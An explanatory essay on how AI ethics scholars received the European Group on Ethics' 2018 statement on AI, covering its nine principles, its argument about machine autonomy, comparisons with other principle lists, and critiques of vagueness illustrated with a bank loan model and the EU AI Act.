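# How AI ethics scholars received and criticised the European Group on Ethics' 2018 statement on AI

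## What the 2018 statement says

The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies (EGE) is an independent body that advises the European Commission, the executive of the European Union. Its *Statement on Artificial Intelligence, Robotics and ‘Autonomous’ Systems* (2018) sets out nine ethical principles for artificial intelligence (AI) and related technologies in twenty pages. Companies, universities and professional associations were writing similar documents at the time, and scholars of AI ethics have mostly read the statement as one more of these principle lists. But the list begins only on page 16, after an argument about what "autonomy" means and why no machine deserves to be called autonomous.

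### The group and its brief

The Commission created a forerunner of the EGE in 1991 to advise on biotechnology. In 1997 it replaced that body with the EGE and widened the brief to all of science and technology, according to the European Commission's *Commission Decision (EU) 2021/156* (2021). The President of the Commission appoints up to fifteen members, who serve unpaid and in a personal capacity. The group's more substantial publications are "opinions", which are full studies with recommendations. When the Commission needs advice sooner, the group may issue a short statement and follow it with an opinion if necessary. This rule, already included in the European Commission's *Commission Decision (EU) 2016/827* (2016), is a reason not to expect the twenty-page statement on AI to be as detailed as a full study.

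Fifteen members of the EGE, chaired by Christiane Woopen, adopted the statement, which is dated 9 March 2018. TU Delft's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) reported that the sole rapporteur, the member in charge of the text, was Jeroen van den Hoven, professor of ethics and technology at Delft University of Technology. Commission staff helped prepare the statement and the Commission's research directorate published it, but the EGE took sole responsibility for its contents. In a notice at the front, the group warned readers not to take its views as the Commission's official position.

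### A patchwork of principles

The EGE concluded from the recent game-playing programs AlphaGo and AlphaZero that some of the most powerful systems are also the most opaque. Nobody could explain exactly how AlphaGo had beaten the human champion at Go, and the data that shape such a system may no longer be available to inspect. The group then raised questions about safety, responsibility, regulation, democracy and transparency. Its sharpest criticism was of social scoring, which it compared to a caste system because scoring turns people who merely have different properties into "different kinds of people".

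The EGE also objected that much of the debate about self-driving cars had narrowed to trolley problems, thought experiments about an unavoidable accident in which the only choice is who dies. It said this framing invites a count of lives lost against lives saved and skips the earlier questions of which design decisions led to the predicament and who weighs the values when they conflict.

The group considered existing efforts a "patchwork of disparate initiatives". It wanted a common international framework that could also inform binding law, and it feared that uneven rules would encourage "ethics shopping", or moving AI work to places with lower standards. In *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society*, Floridi and Cowls (2019) compared the statement with five other lists of principles.

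The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, developed the 23 Asilomar AI Principles with the participants of a conference in January 2017. The Montreal Declaration grew out of a forum at the University of Montreal in November 2017, and the EGE saw only a draft. Mila's *Official Launch of the Montréal Declaration for Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) reports that the declaration started from seven values and that the final version, with ten principles, appeared in December 2018. *Ethically Aligned Design* is a treatise from the IEEE, a professional association of engineers, and 250 people contributed to it. The Partnership on AI, which brings companies together with academics and civil society groups, has eight tenets.

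The remaining list came slightly later than the statement, on 16 April 2018, when a committee of the House of Lords, the upper chamber of the British Parliament, proposed five principles for an AI code. The UK Parliament's *UK can lead the way on ethical AI, says Lords Committee* (2018) prints the fifth principle in full. It would deny AI any "autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive human beings".

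### The nine principles

The EGE based its own list on the fundamental values in the EU Treaties and the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. That gives it a different pedigree from a list that researchers endorse by signing it, since the Charter has the same legal value as the Treaties. But the legal force belongs to the Charter and not to the EGE's wording, and the EGE cites no article of either text for any single principle. It presents the nine together as "basic principles and democratic prerequisites", without sorting one kind from the other. In order, with one demand from each:

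1. Human dignity. The law has to limit the ways in which anyone can lead people to believe that they are dealing with a human being when they are dealing with a machine.
2. Autonomy. People must stay free to decide whether and when to hand a decision to a system, so systems have to be transparent and predictable enough for users to step in or switch them off.
3. Responsibility. Developers should build AI only in ways that serve the social and environmental good of the world, and democratic deliberation has to determine what that good is.
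4. Justice, equity, and solidarity. Developers should prevent discriminatory bias in training data or, failing that, find it, report it and neutralise it as early as they can.
5. Democracy. Everyone should have a right to education or information about new technologies and their ethical implications, so that the public can take part in decisions about them.
6. Rule of law and accountability. Governments and international organisations should make clear who is liable when a system causes damage.
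7. Security, safety, bodily and mental integrity. Before release, developers must test a system's safety for its users and surroundings, its reliability and resistance to hacking, and its emotional safety for the people who interact with it.
8. Data protection and privacy. AI systems must not run on data whose use nobody has consented to.
9. Sustainability. Policy on future technologies has to give priority to protecting the environment.

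In its entry on solidarity, the EGE warned that detailed data about individuals would put pressure on mutual assistance such as social insurance and health care, presumably because people who know their own risks have less reason to pool them. In its entry on privacy, it pointed to a debate about two new rights, without endorsing either: a right to meaningful human contact and a right not to be profiled, measured or nudged.

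### Why the EGE puts "autonomous" in quotation marks

The statement's title deliberately puts the word "autonomous" in quotation marks. In the EGE's view, engineers borrowed the word "autonomy" from philosophy but use it to mean a high degree of automation and independence from human operators. The group accepted that this usage had become common, but called it "somewhat of a misnomer".

1. Autonomy is the capacity to make laws for oneself: to think out and choose the norms one will follow, and with them one's own goals in life.
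2. The mental processes behind this capacity typically involve self-awareness, self-consciousness and "self-authorship according to reasons and values".
3. Only human beings have autonomy in this sense. No artefact has it, "however advanced and sophisticated".
4. Machines therefore cannot have the moral standing of a human person, or human dignity.
5. The ability to take and attribute moral responsibility is part of being a person, so nobody can shift moral responsibility to a machine.
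6. Human dignity is the foundation of human rights, and it requires that people can intervene in matters that concern them. People must therefore keep control, and it is wrong to manage human beings the way one manages objects or data.

For the last step, the EGE borrowed the idea of "meaningful human control" from the debate about weapons that select their own targets. It saw a broad consensus in that debate that responsibility depends on such control.

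The third step is the weak point. The EGE introduces it with a "therefore", but it follows from the first two only if no machine could ever be self-aware or act for reasons, and the group offers no argument for that. The fifth step also claims too much as worded. The EGE counts causality among the senses of responsibility and then rules out machine responsibility "in whatever sense", yet a faulty braking system can cause a death. The demand for human control is better supported than either step, because it rests on the dignity of the people whom a decision affects, and they would have that dignity even if the machine making the decision were self-aware.

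The philosopher Michael Wheeler gives a rival account of autonomy in *Autonomy*, a chapter for the *Oxford Handbook of Ethics of AI*. He never mentions the EGE's statement, although the chapter cites a separate paper on meaningful human control that van den Hoven co-wrote. On his account, a machine governs itself to the extent that it controls its own behaviour, so autonomy can be a matter of degree.

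Wheeler explains what "more" would mean using three measures from a 1996 essay by Margaret Boden, a philosopher of cognitive science. The first is how far an agent's past experience, as opposed to its initial programming, has shaped the mechanisms that direct its behaviour, which machine learning already makes possible to some extent. The second is how far those mechanisms emerge from within the system without an outside designer's plan. Wheeler illustrates emergence with Craig Reynolds's computer simulation of birds, in which a flock holds together and steers around obstacles although each bird follows only three simple rules about its neighbours. The third is how far the agent can reflect on its own mechanisms and change them. An agent, including a machine, can score high or low on each measure, so autonomy becomes a position in a three-dimensional space.

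The EGE and Wheeler disagree partly about the word "autonomy". The EGE reserves it for a demanding capacity, while Wheeler also applies it to the "milder" autonomy of a self-driving car, which is close to what the EGE would call automation. But Wheeler finds Boden's measures insufficient for full autonomy, which requires an agent to arrive at its own life-plan and revise it in the light of experience. That definition is very near the EGE's own. The substantive disagreement is over the third step, the claim that only human beings can be autonomous. The EGE holds that no machine could qualify, however sophisticated, while Wheeler holds that machines may in principle progress from the mild kind to the full kind.

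Neither side proves its case. Wheeler admits that hard problems remain, including what makes a life-plan the agent's own and whether planning a life requires consciousness. The chapter's positive evidence is modest. Some researchers think the brain takes up new values and beliefs by Bayesian inference, a method of updating probabilities on evidence that AI has used for years. This makes one ingredient of autonomy look mechanical but leaves the rest open.

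The disagreement changes little for the machines of 2018. Wheeler discusses an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona after its software had classed the victim as an unknown object, then a vehicle, then a bicycle. Wheeler concludes that the car cannot bear the blame, which is also the EGE's position, but for a different reason. Wheeler excuses the car because it has only a low grade of autonomy, so a machine with a higher grade might not be excused. Their practical advice could also differ. Wheeler tentatively suggests that part of making dangerous machines safer may be to give them more autonomy, so that they can reflect on what their actions do to sentient beings. The EGE wanted people to decide which values technology serves, however powerful machines become.

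### First reception

On the day the statement came out, the European Commission (2018) invited applications for a new expert group on AI. The group's tasks would include drafting ethics guidelines by the end of the year, and the Commission announced that these guidelines would build on "today's statement". WiredGov's *Artificial intelligence* carries the longer press release, in which Carlos Moedas, the commissioner for research, asked what society Europeans want to live in and said that the statement "lays the groundwork for our reply". TU Delft, the rapporteur's university, called the statement the cornerstone of the coming guidelines.

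In its AI strategy of 25 April 2018, the European Commission repeated the promise that the guidelines would build on the EGE's work, and added that they would "take inspiration from other similar efforts". A footnote named the Asilomar and Montreal texts as examples. The EGE's work still came first, but it was no longer the only source. The expert group for which this was planned did not yet have any members, so the strategy is good evidence of the statement's standing in Brussels that spring, but no evidence of how much the guidelines later drew on it.

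Among philosophers, the best-known early appraisal of the statement is in Vincent Müller's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Müller describes the ethics of AI as a very young field with "no authoritative overviews", but makes a partial exception for the EGE's "promising outline". He later recommends the statement as a "useful summary of an ethical framework for AI". Both remarks are warm but made in passing, and Müller gives no reasons for either.

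The encyclopedia's winter 2025 edition keeps both remarks, but Müller may not have reassessed the statement, since the same edition still refers to the expert group's 2019 guidelines as the "latest EU policy document". A shorter treatment, Müller (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, lists the EGE's text only among several "beginnings", without the compliment. This omission is not evidence that Müller later changed his mind. Although the preprint went online in August 2025, the manuscript is dated 15 April 2020, and Müller based it on the encyclopedia entry.

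## Whether the statement agrees with other lists of AI principles

The EGE had complained that work on AI ethics was a patchwork. Floridi and Cowls compared its statement with five other lists of principles and found a degree of overlap they called "impressive and reassuring". The lists do overlap on broad themes, but the comparison is a poor guide to what the EGE asked for, because it groups principles in a way that hides those on which the statement differs most from the other lists.

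### How 47 principles became five

Floridi and Cowls warned that as lists multiplied, similar ones would be redundant, while conflicting ones would confuse people and might create a "market for principles" in which organisations pick whichever they find most appealing. To check whether the lists agreed, they chose documents that were at most three years old, dealt with AI's effects on society as a whole, and came from reputable organisations with many kinds of stakeholders and at least national scope. Six documents met these criteria. *AI4People* (Floridi, Cowls and colleagues, 2018) had already used the same analysis as the basis for 20 policy recommendations. Floridi chaired the AI4People project, and Cowls was its rapporteur.

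The six documents contain 47 principles, which Floridi and Cowls compared with four principles from medical ethics: beneficence (do good), non-maleficence (do no harm), autonomy and justice. They chose these four because they think bioethics is the branch of applied ethics most similar to digital ethics. The four were not quite enough, so they added a fifth, "explicability", which means that people can understand how a system works and know who is responsible for it. They claim that the five together cover all 47.

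| Document | Principles counted | Which of the five it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Asilomar AI Principles | 18 of 23 | All |
| Montreal Declaration (draft) | 7 | All |
| IEEE, *Ethically Aligned Design* | 5 | Beneficence, non-maleficence, explicability |
| EGE statement | 9 | All |
| House of Lords committee | 5 | All |
| Partnership on AI | 3 of 8 | All but autonomy |

Floridi and Cowls left out Asilomar's five "research issues" as too specific to academia and industry, and counted only those Partnership tenets that go beyond the organisation's own objectives. They give no separate figures for Montreal and IEEE. The other four documents account for 35 principles, which leaves twelve for these two. Since the Montreal draft started from seven values, IEEE should have five, and the two papers between them mention five IEEE principles: human rights, well-being, accountability, transparency and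 the avoidance of misuse.

The table's entry for explicability in the Montreal Declaration is hard to check. Floridi and Cowls say the declaration includes this principle, but both papers quote supporting wording only from the other five documents.

### Where the EGE's nine principles went

Neither paper lists the destination of each of the 47 principles. For the EGE's nine, the discussion gives most of the answer:

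| EGE principle | Where it goes |
|---|---|
| Human dignity | Beneficence |
| Autonomy | Autonomy; its clause on transparency also counts as explicability (2019 paper) |
| Responsibility | Non-maleficence (2018 paper) |
| Justice, equity, and solidarity | Justice |
| Democracy | No mention |
| Rule of law and accountability | "Accountability" counts as explicability (2018 paper); no mention of the rule of law |
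| Security, safety, bodily and mental integrity | Probably non-maleficence |
| Data protection and privacy | Non-maleficence |
| Sustainability | Beneficence |

Placing dignity under beneficence, the principle of doing good, changes what dignity means. The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies (EGE) defines dignity as recognition of "the inherent human state of being worthy of respect", and uses it mainly to set limits on passing machines off as human and on how far algorithms may classify people, especially without their knowledge. If a chatbot comforts lonely people more effectively when they take it for a person, the comfort counts in its favour under beneficence. But dignity, as the EGE understands it, is a reason to restrict the pretence even if the comfort is real. Sustainability fits beneficence better, though Floridi and Cowls say the EGE's version is perhaps the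 widest interpretation of beneficence in any of the six documents.

The evidence that the EGE statement includes explicability is weaker than the table suggests. The 2019 paper relies on the word "transparency", which appears only once in the nine principles, in the entry on autonomy, as a condition of human control. The 2018 paper relied on "accountability", from the title of the sixth principle, but that entry is mostly about access to justice, redress and liability for damage. The EGE asks for both halves of explicability, but for different reasons, and never treats them as one principle.

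Floridi and Cowls's five principles leave out democracy. The EGE wanted key decisions about regulating AI to result from democratic debate, and it wanted to protect the "accommodation of a variety of conceptions of the good life" from technologies that interfere with political decisions. The EGE links autonomy to self-determination "through the means of democracy", but Floridi and Cowls explain autonomy as the power to decide which decisions to hand to a machine, which does not cover citizens deciding how to regulate it. The five principles also leave out the right to a fair trial, which the EGE lists under the rule of law.

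### What the claim of agreement assumes

To get from this sorting to the conclusion that the lists agree in substance, one has to assume three things:

1. The six documents are a fair sample of principle lists.
2. The sorting preserves what each principle demands.
3. Documents that use the same word mean the same thing by it.

Floridi and Cowls acknowledge that all six documents in their sample came from initiatives with global scope or from Western liberal democracies. They say the framework would benefit from views from other regions and cultures, particularly China.

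A second weakness, which gets less attention, is that the lists are not independent of one another. The EGE statement names Asilomar, Montreal, IEEE and the Partnership, so the group's members knew of four of the other five initiatives. Some of its wording is also strikingly close to Asilomar's. Under the Asilomar principles, people should choose "how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems", and the EGE wrote that people must be free to choose "whether, when and how to delegate decisions and actions". This looks like borrowing, though it could be coincidence. Borrowing is a form of agreement, but it is weaker evidence than two groups reaching the same principle separately.

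The same caution applies even more strongly to three later documents that Floridi and Cowls add to their table, each of which contains all five principles. These are AI4People's framework, the 2019 guidelines of the Commission's expert group (on which Floridi sat, as he discloses), and a recommendation by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Floridi and Cowls themselves say that the expert group largely adopted their framework and then influenced the OECD. These entries therefore show the framework's influence rather than agreement among separate authors.

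Some of the agreement also comes from the bioethics categories themselves. Almost any recommendation about a technology promotes some good or prevents some harm, so a list of principles could hardly avoid beneficence and non-maleficence, and all six documents contain both. Autonomy and justice are narrower, and the gaps appear there. These gaps count in Floridi and Cowls's favour, as does their decision to add a fifth principle when four proved too few. Both show that the agreement is not just an effect of the sorting, although we can learn very little from the agreement on beneficence and non-maleficence.

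Floridi and Cowls concede that the meaning of each principle is contested and that the documents often use similar terms for different things. If "justice" means one thing to the EGE and another to the Partnership, grouping their principles under justice shows only that they use the same word.

### Control, justice and democracy

The concession matters more on some subjects than on others. On control, the EGE and Asilomar agree that people should decide what to delegate, though the EGE goes further by demanding that users can also step in. The Montreal draft has a similar aim but a different idea of what machines are. In the wording that Floridi and colleagues quote, AI development should strengthen people's autonomy but also "control … the autonomy of computer systems". The EGE denied that computer systems have any autonomy to control. The 2019 paper quotes only the part about human beings,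 so the disagreement does not appear there.

The House of Lords committee's ban on giving AI the power to hurt, destroy or deceive people is an even weaker match for the EGE's principle of autonomy. Floridi and Cowls count the ban as a narrower form of support for autonomy, but a system could comply with it and still give its users no choices, and the EGE's principle was entirely about human choice.

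IEEE has no entry under autonomy or justice. The other five lists all do have one under justice, but what they ask for in its name varies, as three of them show:

- Montreal's drafters wanted AI development to "seek to eliminate all types of discrimination".
- Asilomar's wanted shared benefit and shared prosperity.
- The EGE wanted action against discriminatory bias in data as well as fair access to benefits, and added the protection of solidarity in social insurance and health care.

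Floridi and colleagues note that, of the six, only the EGE's statement includes this kind of solidarity. They suggest that the reason may be geopolitical, since the EGE is a European body. These demands are compatible, but a company could satisfy one and ignore the rest. For example, a lender that removed all racial bias from its credit scores but kept all the profits would meet Montreal's demand but not Asilomar's.

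The lists differ most clearly on democracy. The EGE gives it its own principle and also relies on it in the entry on responsibility. Neither of the two papers quotes anything comparable from Asilomar or IEEE. The Montreal Declaration, at least in its final 2018 version, is the closest to the EGE's statement on this subject, based on evidence from a larger survey.

### What the larger surveys found

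Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence: the Global Landscape of Ethics Guidelines*, collected 84 documents, the statement among them. They searched online collections and Google, followed up references, and kept adding new documents until 23 April 2019. Two researchers then coded the texts and grouped the codes into eleven principles, which gives a much finer picture than five:

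| Principle | Documents out of 84 |
|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 |
| Justice and fairness | 68 |
| Non-maleficence | 60 |
| Responsibility | 60 |
| Privacy | 47 |
| Beneficence | 41 |
| Freedom and autonomy | 34 |
| Trust | 28 |
| Sustainability | 14 |
| Dignity | 13 |
| Solidarity | 6 |

No principle appears in all 84 documents. Jobin and colleagues see a convergence emerging around the five most common, each of which appears in more than half of them. But they also found that guideline writers differ in how they interpret a principle, why they think it matters, which issues, fields or people they apply it to, and how they would put it into practice. Some proposals conflict. For example, larger and more diverse datasets may reduce bias, but they are hard to reconcile with giving individuals more control over their data.

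The three rarest principles (dignity, sustainability and solidarity) all appear in the titles of the EGE's nine. Including them makes the statement unusual, but the five-part scheme makes it look typical because it places dignity and sustainability under beneficence, and solidarity under justice.

Because so few documents discuss dignity and solidarity, the statement has a large influence on how Jobin and colleagues describe them. It is the only source they cite (reference 38) for several points that read like a summary of the field: that dignity means avoiding automated classification, that it means avoiding "unknown human-AI interaction", that new legislation can promote it, and that data practices focused on individuals may replace solidarity with "radical individualism".

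They also appear to make two mistakes about the statement. They report that existing guidelines do not define dignity, except to specify that it belongs to humans and not robots, for which they cite a UNESCO commission. The EGE does briefly define dignity, and also denies that machines have it. Under sustainability, they cite the statement for the idea that corporations should use challenges as an opportunity for innovation. The nearest passage is in the EGE's closing remarks, just after the sustainability entry. There the EGE wanted people to see ethical considerations in general as a stimulus to innovation, and it did not mention corporations.

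Transparency is the most common principle in these lists, which bears on a dispute about whether explicability is a principle in its own right. Floridi and Cowls call explicability "the crucial missing piece" of AI ethics, but all their reasons concern what it does for the other four principles. People have to understand a system to know whether it does good or harm, to decide sensibly what to delegate to it, and to know whom to hold accountable when something goes wrong. These are good reasons to demand explanations, but they make explicability a means. Jobin and colleagues mention the view that transparency is not an ethical principle in itself but a "proethical" condition, which enables or impairs other principles, and they think this might partly explain why it is so common. A defender of explicability can reply that a condition on which everything else depends deserves its own heading,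 or developers will overlook it. That is a convincing reason to include explicability in a checklist, but it does not show that explicability is a fifth value on a par with justice. The EGE did not treat it as one either, and asked for transparency so that people could keep control.

The number 84 also overstates how many independent documents there are. Jobin and colleagues include all six documents that Floridi and Cowls compared, as well as AI4People, which Vayena co-wrote and whose principles are a synthesis of those six. They therefore count a summary of existing lists as a further list supporting the same principles.

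The same thing happens in a smaller survey, Hagendorff's *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), with worse consequences for the EGE. The preprint of October 2019 compares 21 guidelines. Privacy, accountability and fairness each appear in 17 of them, and Hagendorff regards these as the minimum for an ethically sound system. He also points out that the most popular topics are those for which engineers have technical fixes. His sample leaves out the EGE's statement but includes AI4People, so it covers the EGE's principles only through a synthesis that does not mention democracy. He then reports that only the Montreal Declaration addresses "democratic control, governance and political deliberation" of AI, and that it alone explicitly prohibits imposing particular lifestyles on people. This may well be true of his 21 guidelines, but it is wrong as a description of the whole field, because the EGE had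 a principle on democracy in March 2018, and under it defended the variety of ways in which citizens may want to live.

The published version, Hagendorff (2020), brings the sample to 22 by adding a 2019 report from AI Now, a research institute in the United States. It now credits that report as well as Montreal on both points. The sample still omits the European Group's statement. Hagendorff left out documents that refer only to a national context, such as the House of Lords report, but that rule would not exclude a European document.

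The surveys also give reason to doubt that the sample of six is representative. Floridi and Cowls found autonomy in four of their six documents. Hagendorff found it in seven of 22, and Jobin and colleagues in 34 of 84, even though they counted freedom, consent and choice under the same heading. Rudschies, Schneider and Simon, in *Value Pluralism in the AI Ethics Debate*, examined 40 guidelines from 2016 to 2019 and found autonomy in 35 per cent. They conclude that autonomy is the only core principle from the earlier reviews that their data do not support as common ground.

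Rudschies and colleagues also compared those core sets with one another. The sets came from four reviews of the principles that guidelines share, including AI4People and the surveys by Hagendorff and by Jobin and colleagues. Justice and fairness was the only principle in all four. Rudschies and colleagues attributed some of this to different samples, methods and ways of grouping. But if the choice of categories can change the answer this much, a finding that the lists converge on five principles depends a good deal on how the reviewers grouped them.

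Their main objection is to ranking principles by frequency at all, since a count reflects who happens to write guidelines. They divided their 40 documents into 14 from public bodies, 14 from experts and 12 from private companies and found large differences:

| Principle | Public bodies | Experts | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dignity | 42.9% | 50% | 0% |
| Sustainability | 57.1% | 35.7% | 16.7% |
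| Democracy and rule of law | 71.4% | 42.9% | 8.3% |

They list the statement in their bibliography but don't mention it in their discussion, so it was presumably one of the 14 public documents. Ten of those 14 share its concern with democracy, but only one of the 12 companies does. That company, the games software firm Unity Technologies, promised not to knowingly develop AI tools that interfere with "normal, functioning democratic systems of government".

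## Whether the principles are too vague to guide decisions

Even if every list agreed with the EGE's, a developer or a legislator would still have to work out what the principles require. Critics often call principles for AI too vague for this, but "vague" covers three different complaints:

1. A key term has no definition, so people who accept the principle can disagree about what it demands.
2. Two principles conflict, and nothing in the list ranks them.
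3. The list has no procedure for getting from a principle to a decision.

### How the statement does on each complaint

The EGE wrote that AI should not pose "unacceptable risks of harm to human beings", but did not say what makes a risk unacceptable. A company and its critics could both accept that principle and still disagree about every product. Other terms are clear. The group explained accountability as the obligation to give an account of what happened, and liability as the obligation to compensate for damage. Lawyers can use that distinction, since a company may owe an injured person compensation even if it can explain what went wrong.

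The EGE ranked almost none of its principles. The exception is sustainability, where it wanted policies that "ensure the priority of environmental protection", though it did not say whether the environment also comes before safety or privacy. Under the statement, users must be able to switch a system off and the system must be safe for people nearby, but it does not settle whether a driver may switch off automatic braking. The group had asked who should weigh conflicting values but did not answer.

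The entry on safety has the most definite procedure, which requires developers to test their systems before release. It specifies who must act and when, but not how safe a system must be. In the entry on privacy, the EGE wrote only that "exact criteria should be defined and mechanisms established", which leaves the procedure to others.

### A loan model and two principles

Suppose a bank wants to know whether the model it uses to decide who gets a loan disadvantages an ethnic group. Deleting ethnicity from the data does not rule this out, because a postcode or surname can act as a stand-in. The bank has to compare results across groups, which may require ethnicity data that applicants never agreed to give.

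Under principle (d), on justice, a bank should prevent discriminatory bias in its data, or else detect, report and neutralise it. Principle (h), on privacy, rules out running a system on data "for whose use and dissemination no informed consent has been given". The bank could try to satisfy both by asking applicants for their ethnicity. But if many refuse, those who agree may differ from the rest, and a check for bias could miss it.

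The bank then has to choose, and the statement contains no rule for choosing. The EGE wrote "must" in the entry on privacy and only "should" in the one on bias, but it never explained the difference between the two verbs, and it would be odd to favour privacy on that basis. Principle (h) is also stricter than the European data protection law it requires developers to obey, since under that law consent is only one of several grounds for using personal data.

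Van Bekkum (2025), in *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems*, examined how the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, dealt with this clash between non-discrimination and data protection. Article 10(5) of the Act allowed the developers of high-risk systems, as an exception, to use sensitive data such as ethnicity to find and correct bias. That paragraph no longer exists. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) deleted it in July 2026 and moved its conditions to a new article. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 4a*, the bank may use ethnicity data only as far as this is strictly necessary, and only if it meets six conditions:

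1. Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
2. The bank limits re-use of the data and protects it with state-of-the-art measures, such as replacing names with codes.
3. Only authorised people with a duty of confidentiality have access, and the bank documents that access.
4. No other party receives or sees the data.
5. The bank deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
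6. The bank records why it needed the data and why other data would not have been enough.

The conditions do not include the applicants' consent. In the recitals, which explain the reasons for the law, the European Union justified the permission by calling bias detection and correction "a substantial public interest". Data protection law recognises such an interest as a ground separate from consent. So the legislators decided that consent is the principle that gives way for this purpose and under these conditions.

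Article 10(5) covered only developers of high-risk systems. The amendment also extended the permission to organisations that use those systems, and to developers and users of other AI. A bank that bought its loan model can therefore check it too. The National Law Review reported that the EU's data protection authorities had recommended in January 2026 that such uses of sensitive data remain strictly necessary and clearly limited.

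The permission already applies, but the Act does not yet require the bank to look for bias. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the amendment postponed the obligations for one large group of high-risk systems, including credit scoring, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

Article 4a is also vague in places. People can disagree about what is "strictly necessary", and the fourth condition seems to stop the bank from showing the data to an outside auditor, who might be the best person to check it. But the article contains a ranking and a procedure that nobody could have derived from the statement. A law that banned any use of ethnicity data without consent would have fitted principle (h) at least as well as Article 4a fits principle (d).

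### Why principles work better in medicine

The best-known argument that principles cannot do this work alone is about lists in general. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, started from the finding that AI principles resemble those of medical ethics. He took his European example from the guidelines of the Commission's High-Level Expert Group, which appeared a year after the EGE's statement. In his view the resemblance is misleading, because medicine has four things that AI development lacks:

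1. **A shared aim.** Doctors and patients both want the patient to be well, and doctors have a fiduciary duty, which is a legal duty to put another person's interests first. Developers in private companies owe that duty mainly to shareholders, and nobody in AI development has the patient's place.
2. **Professional norms.** The American Medical Association's code dates from 1847 and has become very detailed. Abuses in medical research led to further rules, such as the Nuremberg Code of 1947. AI developers come from many disciplines and may never see the people whom their decisions harm.
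3. **Tested methods.** Medicine has ethics committees, licensing and a stock of precedents. Doctors rarely reason directly from the four principles, and mostly follow institutional policies that already take them into account.
4. **Accountability.** Legal and professional bodies can punish doctors who break the rules.

Mittelstadt's third point matters most for the claim of agreement. People have to make value judgements at every stage of turning "fairness" into a technical requirement, and Mittelstadt argues that each judgement needs its own justification. Broad support for the principle therefore does not amount to support for the requirement. Jobin and colleagues similarly found that guideline writers agree on headings but disagree about what those headings mean.

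Mittelstadt considers the objection that hospitals and drug companies face commercial pressure too, and replies that strict regulation prevents them from sacrificing patients to profit. But if regulation is what protects patients, the law could give similar protection to people affected by AI, without AI development first becoming a profession with centuries of shared norms. Mittelstadt accepts something close to this, writing that if AI ethics led to a regulatory framework with clear duties towards users and the people whose data a system uses, "a principled approach could be deemed successful".

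That concession helps the EGE, which wanted its principles to inform binding law and asked the Commission to investigate whether existing legal instruments were enough. A parliament can impose duties and penalties on developers even if they share no professional culture. But the lack of a tested method is as much a problem for legislators as for engineers, as the loan model shows. The EGE also addressed some of its demands, such as testing before release, directly to developers, so pointing to binding law does not fully answer the criticism.

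### Whether principles are useless

In an early experiment, *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018), McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill gave eleven short scenarios to 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. Some participants first saw the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body. The researchers found no statistically significant difference in any scenario between the decisions of those who had seen the code and those who had not, among either students or professionals.

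Hagendorff took this experiment as evidence that guidelines have almost no effect on developers. It is reasonable evidence that showing people a code once does little. But it only tested the effect of reading a page before a questionnaire, which is not how doctors learn medical ethics, and with 168 participants it could have missed a small effect. It also did not test whether a list of principles can influence legislators.

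Luke Munn went further in *The Uselessness of AI Ethics* (2022), which is also about principles in general. One of his charges is that words such as "fairness" fall apart into incompatible goals as soon as anyone examines them. For fairness, simple arithmetic proves him right about the incompatibility. Suppose that 80 of 100 applicants in group A would repay a loan, but only 50 of 100 in group B. In both groups, the bank's model approves 90 per cent of those who would repay and 20 per cent of those who would not:

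| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay, and approved | 72 of 80 | 45 of 50 |
| Would not repay, and approved | 4 of 20 | 10 of 50 |
| Total approved | 76 | 55 |
| Share of approved applicants who repay | 95% | 82% |

The model is equally likely to approve good payers from either group, and the same is true of bad payers. But group B gets fewer loans, and its approved applicants are less likely to repay. The bank could instead equalise the number of loans or the share of approved applicants who repay, but then the error rates would differ between the groups. The bank cannot have all three kinds of equality as long as the groups repay at different rates and the model is useful but sometimes approves people who default.

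The EGE demands that developers neutralise "discriminatory biases" but does not specify which kind of fairness the bank should choose. There is still a case for keeping the principle general, because no definition could deliver all three kinds and the best choice for loans may be wrong for medical screening. A guideline can then require developers to choose a measure, test their system against it and publish the choice. Outsiders could check whether they had done so. The EGE's statement has no such requirement. It comes closest in demanding that developers report bias, but it does not specify to whom.

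Elizabeth Seger defends principles on other grounds in *In Defence of Principlism in AI Ethics and Governance* (2022). She largely gives up on deriving rules from principles, and argues that principles are valuable mainly because they influence the culture of AI development. This influence would presumably build up over years, so the 2018 experiment could not have detected it, and Seger's claim is hard to test.

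### From principles to instructions

In *Artificial intelligence ethics guidelines for developers and users*, Ryan and Stahl tried to make principles more useful by extracting detailed instructions from 91 guidelines for organisations that develop or use AI. Unlike Mittelstadt's argument, theirs draws on the EGE's statement by name throughout, on subjects from safety and liability to telling people that they are dealing with a machine.

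The result is far more detailed than any list of nine principles, but it would not help the bank. Under privacy, Ryan and Stahl cite the EGE for the instruction to obtain informed consent. Under fairness, they cite other guidelines for the instruction to look for unfair bias at every stage of development and eliminate it. They do not rank these instructions, and they acknowledge that someone still has to check the instructions for consistency and decide what to do when principles conflict.

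Turning the statement into advice for companies also changed its recommendation on responsibility. The EGE wanted a "fair and clear allocation of responsibilities" through law, including liability for damage. Ryan and Stahl cite the statement and another document to support their advice that an organisation using AI should allocate responsibilities clearly among its own people. A company could follow this sensible advice while the law still left an injured person with nobody to sue.

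More detailed guidelines do not necessarily make compliance measurable. In *All that glitters is not gold*, Rees and Müller (2022) compared documents from Google, the British government, the IEEE and the EU. (Müller here is the computer scientist Berndt Müller, not the philosopher Vincent Müller.) The EU document was the High-Level Expert Group's guidelines, not the EGE's statement. They concluded that none of the four documents specified who would enforce the measures, which of them were mandatory, or how to measure them. They likened the demand for "robust" AI to telling a human being to be good. They judged the IEEE's document most favourably, which applied its principles to specific examples. The EGE's statement does not do this for any of its nine principles.

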